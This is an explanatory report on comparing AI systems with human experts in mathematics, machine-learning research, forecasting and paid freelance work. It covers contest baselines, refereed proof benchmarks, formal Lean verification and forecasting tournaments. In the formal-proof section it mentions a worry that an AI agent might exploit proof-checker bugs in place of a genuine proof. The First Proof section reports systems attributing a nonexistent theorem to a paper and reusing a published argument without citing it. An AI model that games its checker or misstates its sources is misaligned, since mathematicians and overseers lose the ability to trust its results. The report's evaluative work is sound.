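None of these percentages measures how well people would do. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest that Epoch AI held at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 30 March 2025 to find out. About 40 people took part, and they had to show exceptional ability, for example through a PhD or, for undergraduates, a very strong competition record. The organisers divided them into eight teams of four or five. Most teams were about half undergraduates and half subject experts.

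Each team had four and a half hours for 23 problems. Members could search the internet and write code but could not use generative AI or ask anyone outside the team. Seven were general problems that a strong undergraduate could understand. The other 16 came from topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. Epoch AI chose these topics to suit the experts who had signed up, because it wanted to compare reasoning and thought that a random selection would mostly have shown that AI systems know more mathematics than any one person.

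The average team solved 19% of the problems, and the teams generally ranged from 13% to 26%. Pooling all eight teams' results, by counting every problem that at least one team solved, gives 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its medium reasoning setting, solved 22%. Whether the AI system outperformed the humans depends on which of these figures we use:

| Human standard | Share solved | Problems out of 23 | o4-mini, with 5 solved |
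|---|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | About 4.4 | Ahead |
| Top of the teams' usual range | 26% | 6 | Behind |
| All eight teams pooled | 35% | 8 | Behind |

Only a few problems separate these verdicts. If o4-mini had solved one fewer, it would have been just behind the average team.

The average is probably too low a standard, because no team had experts in all four advanced subjects, so some teams faced problems that none of their members had the background to attempt. Pooling the teams' results corrects for this but gives the humans up to eight chances at each problem, while o4-mini had one. Epoch AI thought a fair human score for the contest lay between the two, at about 20–30%, a range that includes o4-mini's 22%.

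The pooled figure is lower than one might expect. If each team had independently had a 19% chance of solving each problem, the eight teams together would have solved about 81% of them. Instead, the teams gave roughly 35 correct answers to only eight problems, an average of more than four teams per solved problem, and no team solved the other 15. The teams mostly succeeded on the same problems.

AI systems can also solve more problems when they have extra attempts. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in one run and a total of eight over two runs. By October 2025, AI systems had together solved 57% of FrontierMath problems at least once, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. Pooled human scores are best compared with pooled AI scores like these, and an average human team's score with the score from an average AI run.

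### Adjusting for difficulty

The contest problems were also harder than FrontierMath as a whole, because 70% of them were in Tier 3, compared with 40% of the full test at the time. To estimate how the teams would have done on the full test, Epoch AI calculated their success rate in each tier and weighted the rates by the tiers' shares of the full test:

adjusted score = 0.20 × Tier 1 rate + 0.40 × Tier 2 rate + 0.40 × Tier 3 rate

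This raised the average team from 19% to about 30% and the pooled teams from 35% to about 52%. The same formula raised o4-mini from 22% to about 37%. But Epoch AI had already run o4-mini on the full test, where it scored 19%, so the adjusted figure was nearly twice the actual score in the one case that could be checked.

The arithmetic shows how fragile it is. Of the ways to divide o4-mini's five correct answers among the tiers, only one gives about 37%:

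| Tier | Contest problems | Solved by o4-mini | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 20% | 5 points |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 40% | 27 points |
| 3 | 16 | 2 | 40% | 5 points |
| Total | 23 | 5 | 100% | 37 points |

Three Tier 2 problems carry 40% of the weight, so each is worth 13 percentage points. Epoch AI suspects that the contest's Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems were easier than usual for their tiers, which would inflate everyone's adjusted score.

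The adjustment can change which side appears to be ahead. On the contest problems, o4-mini scored slightly higher than the average team, but its measured 19% on the full test is well below the team's adjusted 30%. The contest comparison is more reliable because both sides attempted the same problems. If the adjustment inflated the human scores as much as it inflated o4-mini's, the average team would have scored about 15% on the full test and the pooled teams about 27%.

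Epoch AI nevertheless settled on 30–50% as the most informative human baseline, and expected AI systems to clearly pass it by the end of 2025. The exact baseline now matters little, because Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 in June 2026, far above even the pooled and adjusted human baseline of 52%. Correcting the faulty problems is unlikely to explain the gap.

But the baseline comes from strong people working under time pressure. Each team of four or five had about 50 person-minutes per problem, on a test whose typical problem takes a specialist several hours. Epoch AI thought people might do substantially better with more time. Nobody has measured how a full set of specialists would score with several days each, which would be a much better comparison for a system that now solves nearly every problem.

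### What a test with known answers leaves out

Every FrontierMath problem has an author who knows the answer, and every IMO problem has a solution before the students see it. Humans collectively would therefore score close to 100% on both tests. An AI system can outperform any individual or team on them, but its score can't show that it has gone beyond what humans already know.

The problem setter has also already done much of a research mathematician's work by choosing a question worth asking, making it precise and confirming that it has an answer within reach. A research mathematician may spend months finding out that a question was the wrong one, or invent a definition whose value becomes clear only when other people use it. Neither activity fits into a four-and-a-half-hour exam or produces a number that a program can check against a stored answer.

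The IMO tests proofs, but only ones short enough for a student to write in an afternoon. Research-level proofs were harder for AI systems in the same month that Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on Tier 4. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the best model got six out of ten on a set of unseen problems called First Proof.

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that designers of new reasoning tests would have to give up at least one of four properties: text-only problems, short tasks, easy grading, and experts who still outperform the AI. In September, Epoch AI released a test of 68 problems, drawn from problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August. The test is easy to grade because AI systems must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, but it has no human baseline, since no person had solved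 any of the 68 when Epoch AI chose them.

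## Mathematicians' judgements of AI research work

Research problems have no answer key, so mathematicians have to judge an AI system's work on them. Companies, journalists and colleagues ask them whether a proof is correct, how hard or original it is, what kind of human mathematician the system resembles, and what AI will do next.

Referees or a computer can settle whether a proof is correct. Anyone can check a specific forecast once enough time has passed. Originality is only partly checkable, because a literature search can show that an idea is old but not that it is good. People often remember the comparison with a human mathematician, which is the hardest judgement to check.

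### The graduate-student comparison

In September 2024, Fields Medalist Terence Tao tried OpenAI's o1 on a hard problem in complex analysis. Willison (2024) quotes him as saying that the model could reach a correct and well-written solution if given a lot of hints, but did not find the key ideas by itself and made some serious mistakes. Tao compared the experience to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student", and said earlier models had been closer to an incompetent one.

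Comparing the system to a student shows anyone who has supervised students how much supervision it needs, which a test score does not. They would expect to supply the main idea, leave the writing to the model and check everything.

Tao's comparison is hard to reproduce because he chose the problem and the hints, and another supervisor would have different students in mind. In one version of the remark, he calls the model a "static simulation" of a student, presumably because a real one improves over the years. To test the comparison properly, researchers would have to give several graduate students the same problem and hints, then ask a supervisor to rate all the conversations without knowing which was the model's. Tao's words "roughly on par" make it fairly clear that he was giving an impression.

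By 2026 Tao was talking more about usefulness. At a conference that March, he called current models "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics, according to OpenAI's *Terence Tao*. It also says he uses ChatGPT to write code and make images for his papers. OpenAI benefits from this quotation, but the claim is modest and easier to check than the older one, since we can see whether mathematicians use the tools.

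Other people now compare AI results with famous human results. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) rate at least three of the proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026 as "Fields Medal level". This rating applies to the theorems and does not mean that the system could do everything a Fields medallist does, such as deciding what to work on for ten years.

Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, belongs to a group of mathematicians and physicists that advised OpenAI on the same release. The group gives no rating in its statement, which the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) reproduces in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*. The group warns readers not to take its advice as a judgement of the results' impact, and leaves that assessment to the mathematical community as a whole.

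### Experts reading AI reasoning in 2025

Two exercises from 2025 used a set procedure instead of relying on one person's impression. In one, Epoch AI asked 14 mathematicians to read 29 complete records of o3-mini's reasoning on FrontierMath problems. They found that the model knew a great deal of mathematics but relied on informal guesses where a mathematician would want a proof. FrontierMath's automatic marking cannot detect this reliance on guesses.

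*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release, with experts marking the full proofs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the points. Every other model earned less than 5%, or about two points out of 42, although several did well on contests that require only a final answer.

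Both findings are long out of date as descriptions of AI. Two systems reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad only four months after *Proof or Bluff?*. The methods have dated less. Experts also read whole proofs in First Proof, the largest later exercise.

### First Proof

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) test AI systems on questions that mathematicians have answered in their own research but not yet published. They explain that AI systems have become so good at searching the literature that it is difficult to tell whether a system has solved a problem or found an existing solution. In February 2026 they posted ten such questions, each of which had a human proof of roughly five pages or less, and kept the answers encrypted for about a week.

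The organisers called this first batch of ten questions an experiment because it was small and had no marking scheme. AI systems solved at least six, according to Harvard FAS, but some answers were nearly impossible to check. Some entries came from long conversations between AI systems and mathematicians, and Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, asked how anyone could judge how much of such an answer was human.

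For the second batch, the organisers therefore ran every system themselves, with 24 hours, one attempt and no human help. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the marking. Thirty specialists marked the solutions, three for each problem, and two or three of them read each solution without knowing which system had written it. Referees gave a solution with a gap "minor revisions" if they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it unsupervised, and "major revisions" or a rejection otherwise. A solution with correct mathematics passed even if it was badly written.

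Three of the four systems were harnesses, programs that call publicly available models many times. The fourth was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. These are the editors' decisions on their 39 solutions:

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
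| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | About $1,014 |

The first two categories count as solved, so ProofCouncil solved six problems. It returned nothing for a seventh because of errors on OpenAI's servers, and would probably have solved that one too, since ChatGPT solved it on its own. UCLA's harness solved the same five problems as ChatGPT, its base model, at 41 times the cost. Momus had technical faults during its run, so its result may understate what it can do.

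The referees' reports show why this kind of marking needs specialists. On problem 5, about a random process, ChatGPT cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere. The whole difficulty of the problem lay in that difference, which a non-specialist could easily have missed. On problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem practically identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's contributor, Larry Guth, but that paper contains no such theorem. More generally, the systems tended to be meticulous about routine steps but vague about the hardest ones.

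First Proof also made originality easier to judge, because contributors described each problem's difficulty and novelty before any system attempted it. Richard Schwartz wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution to problem 2 that did not resemble his own work. All three systems that solved it followed the outline of a paper he had published. Two even copied the paper's labels, and neither cited it as the source of the argument. But the second half of ProofCouncil's proof contained a construction that surprised the referees, and its solution to problem 5 was new and proved a slightly stronger intermediate result than the human proof did.

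The advance statements let us test the graduate-student comparison as well:

| Problem | Human time, as the contributors described it | Systems that solved it |
|---|---|---|
| 7, combinatorial topology | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1, computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4, metric geometry | About two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| 10, von Neumann algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |
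| 5, stochastic equations | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6, lattice theory | Four to five months, including work on a larger conjecture | 2 of 3 |

The four systems' results do not match the abilities of any single kind of student. All four failed problem 10, which its contributor considered a good test of a strong third- or fourth-year graduate student, and problem 8, which its contributors thought an advanced student in the area could solve. But two of them gave flawless solutions to problem 6, which came out of months of work by two professional mathematicians.

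Nature reported that the systems had fallen short of top mathematicians' problem-solving skills. The comparison is slightly odd, because no mathematician attempted the ten problems. A leading specialist in metric geometry would probably struggle with von Neumann algebras, and I would not expect any one person to solve six of the problems in 24 hours.

The problems were also not a random sample of research questions. The organisers first gave them to several ordinary models with a 30-minute limit, and those models failed all ten. But every problem had a human proof of at most eight pages, which leaves out most major theorems.

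A third batch of problems followed in October 2026, with human proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now using newer models, solved nine of the ten problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. Each problem was solved by at least one of the five entrants. Humanize, the only entrant built on a freely downloadable model (Moonshot's Kimi K3), cost about $2,000 and solved none. Reviewers thought it generally less capable than the best model of December 2025.

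First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that the referees this time scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, and that wrong answers lost points, so a system scored higher by giving no answer than by giving a wrong one. Citations had improved but were adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. The two batches had different problems, but the third is unlikely to have been simply easier, because its proofs were longer.

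### Open problems

An AI system that solves an open problem has outdone every mathematician who tried it, but we cannot tell from a list of solutions how often the system fails. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results on problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that the company had spent less than $2,000 on each and had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success.

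Several other reports give the number of problems attempted. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that an AI agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (2.5%) and 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences (9%). OpenAI's October release contained 372 results from about 4,000 problems attempted. Aaronson describes this as a success rate of roughly 10%, after a single attempt of about three hours per problem, on questions that whole communities had worked on for years.

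That 10% includes partial results. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI considered 63% of the 372 problems fully solved, or about 234, which is 6% of those attempted. The rate also depends on who picks the problems, and OpenAI had given a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) avoids selection by the developer by testing models on conjectures randomly sampled from mathematicians' papers.

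*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a post by the blogger djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts how many have been resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026. This is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the highest yearly count was four.

This is better evidence than a list of announcements, because the ranking does not depend on what AI happened to solve. But the ranking measures attention, and papers may mention a conjecture often because it is a convenient assumption rather than because hundreds of people are trying to prove it. The count also does not separate the AI systems' contributions from those of the people who worked with them. Still, the jump from at most four a year to 32 in half a year is far too large to be an effect of the ranking.

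The evidence does not seem to support the sceptical explanation that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, where a single strange object settles the matter. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. OpenAI's October release had almost the same share as the AI results, at 78 of 372.

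### What formal proof settles

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says where a certain function equals zero, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than humans have ever written in that language. Alpöge had also tried to produce an English version. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that this version passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

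No referee could read that, and none had to. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later on four grounds:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where specialists had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output file.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
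- The proof is valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

The last check mattered more than it would have a few years ago. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unprompted, but he had just finished a checker that comes with a formal proof of its correctness, and the communities used it to check Alpöge's code.

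The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that no human can claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician can confirm with full certainty that it is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities say they have "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

The communities have a much stronger case on correctness. The proof could be wrong only if every checker had wrongly accepted it, whereas a few human referees regularly miss errors in papers of ordinary length. The association's case is stronger on understanding. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expected the proof to stand but thought that mathematicians would not be satisfied with 17 million lines of code. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked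 in Lean*, reports his view that extracting the ideas will take years.

Formal verification also catches errors only in proofs that have been formalized. When OpenAI released its results in October, 42% had a complete Lean certificate, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. One withdrawn result, on the Hodge conjecture, failed because of a sign error, the kind of mistake that Lean catches.

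According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a proof that a computer has accepted still needs separate evidence on whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, whether the result is new, whether it matters, and what the humans contributed.

Importance is the clearest case. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about two similar formulas. The determinant and the permanent of a square grid of numbers are both sums of products, each taking one entry from every row and column. The determinant gives half of these products a minus sign, which makes it easy to compute. Anthropic proved that the permanent of an n × n grid needs at least about 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) additions and multiplications, for some constant c. No polynomial number of steps is enough, because n^k equals 2^(k log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually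 outgrows any fixed multiple of log n.

Lean can be used to check that all of this is correct, but not whether it is important. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". Drawing on his knowledge of the field, he added that researchers had spent years preparing to attack the problem with algebraic geometry, but Anthropic's proof uses essentially none. He also noted that the proof gives no technique for P versus NP, the more famous question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

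Originality can take longer to judge. Dana Moshkovitz had worked since about 2009 on the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to some problems. On the night OpenAI released a proof, she called it "alien craziness" and said the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. After studying it for about three weeks with colleagues and GPT-6 Astra, she could identify the new idea, a way of encoding information that she calls "Hadamard with a noise test", and explain it in a two-hour talk.

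Experts have objected to how earlier work was credited even when they accepted the proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, and the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it rests on. First Proof's referees had made the same complaint about much smaller results.

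The human contribution is the hardest part to establish, because the Lean code would be the same whoever supplied the ideas. Torres summarises a report in Quanta Magazine that contrasts Alpöge's months of guiding Claude with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Both are AI achievements, but only OpenAI's results show what a system can do without expert guidance.

The companies also publish differently. Anthropic gave an idea from its model to two researchers, Virginia Williams and Josh Alman, and paid them to write a readable paper. OpenAI posted hundreds of unpolished manuscripts for anyone to explain. Aaronson sees problems with both approaches. The first lets a company choose which mathematicians get to present its discoveries, and the second leaves people racing to do work that may earn them little credit.

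Human mathematicians have also become harder to judge. One group of theoretical computer scientists has proposed that hiring committees look at at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and test much more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them.

### Forecasts

Predictions about AI in mathematics are often too vague to check. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) sets out a template with the blanks a checkable prediction would need to fill in: which AI tools will accomplish which research tasks in which fields, at what expense, with how much human supervision, and with what success rate and quality. Two people who seem to disagree about what AI will do may simply have filled in these blanks differently.

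Tao's 2024 remark came with a forecast that one or two further improvements might produce a "competent graduate student", at which point the tool could be of significant use in research. AI is now clearly of significant use in research, including Tao's own, though nobody can say exactly when it reached the level of a competent graduate student.

Specific forecasts have often been too cautious. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, as saying that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035. But experts can also be too optimistic. The contributors of problem 8 in First Proof's second batch gave a sufficiently advanced system a 40–50% chance of producing a clear and correct proof, and all four systems failed, though one problem is too little to show that the estimate was wrong.

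Experts sometimes fail to consider the outcome that actually occurs. In October 2026 OpenAI found a way to multiply two n × n matrices in roughly n^2.25 steps. A writer on Fortnow's blog expected either that someone would soon improve on the exponent 2.25 or that nothing would happen for a long time, by which he meant perhaps 35 days. About a month later, OpenAI proved that arithmetic methods cannot do better than 2.25. The writer admitted that he had never thought of such a proof.

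The experts now disagree most sharply about P versus NP. Fortnow (2026), in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, believes that P and NP are different but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, whether by a person or a machine. A proof would have to rule out every possible efficient algorithm, including every neural network, and he sees no good approach. He compares using language models on the problem to having many cavemen work together to reach the moon.

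Aaronson wrote in late November that he felt, for the first time, that a proof that P ≠ NP was "not far". He had just seen a series of AI results in the same field, several on problems that specialists had thought out of reach. Fortnow discounts these results because none supplies a method that would work against all algorithms. OpenAI's October release contained no proof that P ≠ NP, and Aaronson assumes that OpenAI had tried to find one.

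## Comparisons with groups of experts on longer tasks

Nobody knows how a specialist would have done on the First Proof problems in 24 hours. The direct way to find out is to recruit a group of experts, give them and the AI system the same task, time and tools, and report everyone's results. Epoch AI did this in its FrontierMath contest, which lasted only four and a half hours. Other researchers have used tasks that take a professional a day or more, such as a machine learning experiment or a freelance design project.

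The full range of human results is more informative than the average. An AI system that scores slightly above the experts' average might be ahead of nearly all of them if one very good expert raises the average, or behind more than half of them if a few failures lower it.

### How reliable human baselines are

Most human baselines fall well short of this design. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 studies that measured human performance for comparison with AI models. Common faults were too few participants, little information about how they were recruited, and different conditions for people and models.

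Small samples are a particular problem for claims that an AI system beat every expert. The best of n people chosen at random from a population is, on average, at its n/(n + 1) quantile. With five people, that is only the 83rd percentile, and with 60 it is the 98th.

Wei and colleagues recommend that researchers first decide which population the human baseline should represent, then recruit enough people from it to detect the difference they care about. They also recommend testing humans and AI systems under the same conditions and including a measure of uncertainty for both sets of results. Similarly, under the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developers should state how they recruited participants, how many took part and what qualifications they had.

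*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) concluded that claims of superhuman results on language tests were not adequately grounded. It recommended training and paying human participants properly, to match the effort that goes into improving the AI systems. It also recommended that researchers publish each person's answers, so that others can calculate the best and worst human scores.

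### RE-Bench and the time limit

RE-Bench, which the AI evaluation organisation METR published in 2024, is one of the more careful comparisons. In it, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at seven machine learning research tasks. One task was to make code run faster on a graphics processor, another was to repair a language model whose internal representations of words had been scrambled, and a third was to use small experiments to predict the best settings for a much larger training run.

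Each task came with a working but poor starting solution. METR scaled the scores so that this solution scored 0 and its own strong reference solution scored 1. About 82% of the expert attempts scored above 0, and 24% matched or beat the reference solution.

METR gave the same tasks to AI agents, which are models that work on a task by themselves over many steps and can run code. The agents used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview. Which side did better depended on the time allowed:

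| Total time per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best AI agent scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best AI agent |

The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, so they had results while the experts were still reading the code. One agent wrote graphics-processor code that ran faster than any expert's. But the experts learned more from their early attempts and kept improving. The two-hour comparison may be slightly unfair to the experts, because they knew they had eight hours and had no reason to hurry.

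The 32-hour result needs more care, since no expert worked for 32 hours. METR combined several attempts and kept the best score. It did the same for the agents, which often did better with many short attempts than with one long one. Keeping the best of many attempts helps a lot at first and then less and less. If the scores of independent half-hour attempts followed a normal distribution, the expected best score would rise as follows:

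| Total time | Half-hour attempts | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 4 | 1.0 |
| 8 hours | 16 | 1.8 |
| 32 hours | 64 | 2.3 |

Going from eight to 32 hours therefore gives such an agent only about half a standard deviation more. The experts go from one eight-hour attempt to the best of four, which adds a full standard deviation. Some of their large lead at 32 hours probably comes from this difference.

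Any comparison on long tasks therefore has to state its time limit, though the limit could be on spending instead. METR paid an expert roughly $1,900 for an eight-hour attempt, while an agent's run of the same length cost about $120. Equal spending would have given the agents about 15 runs for each human attempt.

The agents in RE-Bench are two years old, so its results are weak evidence of where the order would change for current systems. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks in September 2026, as part of judging whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. One task was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Evaluators can use the standing human record in such a competition as a reference point without hiring anyone.

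### Experts' finished work as the reference

Several of the newest studies also use work that experts have already done. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions on 86 of 100 Scientific Coding* (2026) describes one in which AI agents received a working scientific program and had up to 12 hours to improve it. The evaluators then ran the result on hidden test cases and compared its score with that of an expert's solution to the same task:

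| Model | Tasks on which it beat the expert solution, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 81 |
| GLM-5.3 | 67 |
| Grok 4.7 | 61 |

Claude led by more than five points on 72 of the tasks, so most of its wins were not marginal. But each model attempted each task only once, and the difference between 86 and 81 could easily be due to chance.

EconoTimes does not name the study or report who the experts were or how long they worked, so we can't tell how high a standard the 86 wins represent. In RE-Bench, three quarters of the expert attempts failed to match the reference solution, so beating a reference can be much harder than beating a typical expert. It can also be easier, if the expert wrote the reference program for another purpose and never tried to get the best possible score.

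The origin of the human work is clearer in *FrontierCS 2* (2026), which grades most of its tasks against code that researchers released with their computer science papers. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the benchmark's creators deleted each paper's main contribution from its code and asked AI agents to write something better. The agents had five hours and no internet access. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of the 48 tasks (58%) and GPT-6 Astra on 22.

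This is an impressive result against published research, but the agents had some advantages over the researchers. They could tell from the missing code where an improvement was possible, which the researchers had to discover for themselves. The agents had no internet access, so they couldn't look up the paper, but the model might have seen it in training.

Claude Opus 5.5's success rates of 86% and 58% are compatible because the first study gave it more than twice as long and a program that already worked. Both studies had only one human solution per task, so they cannot show how much experts differ.

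### Two standards in forecasting

Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, runs both an open contest and a match between two selected teams, so the two approaches can be compared in forecasting. In summer 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the contest, and the match ended in a statistical tie.

The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting contest open to both beginners and experienced forecasters. AI systems can take part but cannot win prizes. Metaculus publishes new questions each week. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a season has about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. In the spring 2026 Cup, two humans finished ahead of an AI system from the company Preseen.

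*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) includes a leaderboard for the summer contest from 20 August. An AI system called laertes was first with 661 points, followed by two humans with 621 and 588, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. By the end of the season, no human was in the top two. AFP reported that no AI system had won the Cup before.

De Neufville, who works with Preseen, warns that such placings are more like results from exhibitions than from strict head-to-head contests. A calculation supports this. If the ten leaders in August had been equally good and had finished in random order, AI systems would still have taken the top two places 22% of the time (5/10 × 4/9).

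A percentile in the Cup is also hard to interpret, because many people answer only a few questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own AI systems came 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. But it also came 33rd among the 54 people who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group.

The team match reduces these problems by choosing the humans for their track record and comparing both sides on the same questions. In the spring 2026 match, a team of ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the 297 questions given to the AI systems, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. Their opponents were the top ten of the 173 AI systems on the leaderboard.

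Metaculus scores each team by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, multiplied by 100, and averages the difference between the teams. A negative score means that the AI team did worse. The last column shows what each difference would mean on a question where the professionals gave the actual outcome a 50% chance:

| Season | AI team's score against the professionals | Probability from the AI team if the professionals gave 50% |
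|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 45% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 46% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 42% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 41% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The scores come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The AI team appeared to get worse in early 2025, although models were improving. Small changes in this table mean little because the questions and teams differed between seasons, but the improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is large.

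The summer difference has a p-value of 0.935, which means two equally good teams would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. This does not prove the teams were equally good, because the p-value implies a standard error of about three points, and the true difference could plausibly be as large as six points in either direction.

When Wilson ranked the same forecasters individually, the top four were all professionals, and professionals held six of the top ten places, down from nine in the previous season. The teams may have been closer to each other than the best individuals were because combining ten forecasts cancels out some of their errors, which perhaps helped the AI systems more. The choice of systems also mattered, as all 274 AI systems combined scored −12.08, much worse than the top ten combined.

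In the summer of 2026, an AI won the Cup, the teams tied, and humans led among individuals. The team result is the best evidence about typical accuracy because its participants were selected and it averages over many questions. The Cup result is better evidence that the strongest AI systems can now compete for first place.

Metaculus's professionals answered the same new questions as the AI systems, but other forecasting comparisons use older human results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares current models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human results date from a single exercise in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how those people would do on today's questions. The objection is sound, although Good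 Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer. It matters less now because the Metaculus match, which used current human forecasts, gave a similar result.

### Paid freelance work

Forecasting questions, like contest problems, have short answers and clear scoring. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether AI agents can do work that clients pay for. It uses 240 projects collected from experienced freelancers, including architectural plans, animations, product designs and data analysis. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633.

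An agent receives the client's instructions and files. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that a majority of the evaluators pass. Evaluators agreed 94% of the time, though they spent only about 11 minutes on each judgement.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had a pass rate of 2.5%, or six of the 240 projects. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported pass rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

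Some of this improvement comes from better test conditions. For the mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs. It also added a second agent to criticise the first one's work until the second agent approved it or the budget ran out. Claude Fable 5's budget was $150 per project, not far below the median human cost of $200.

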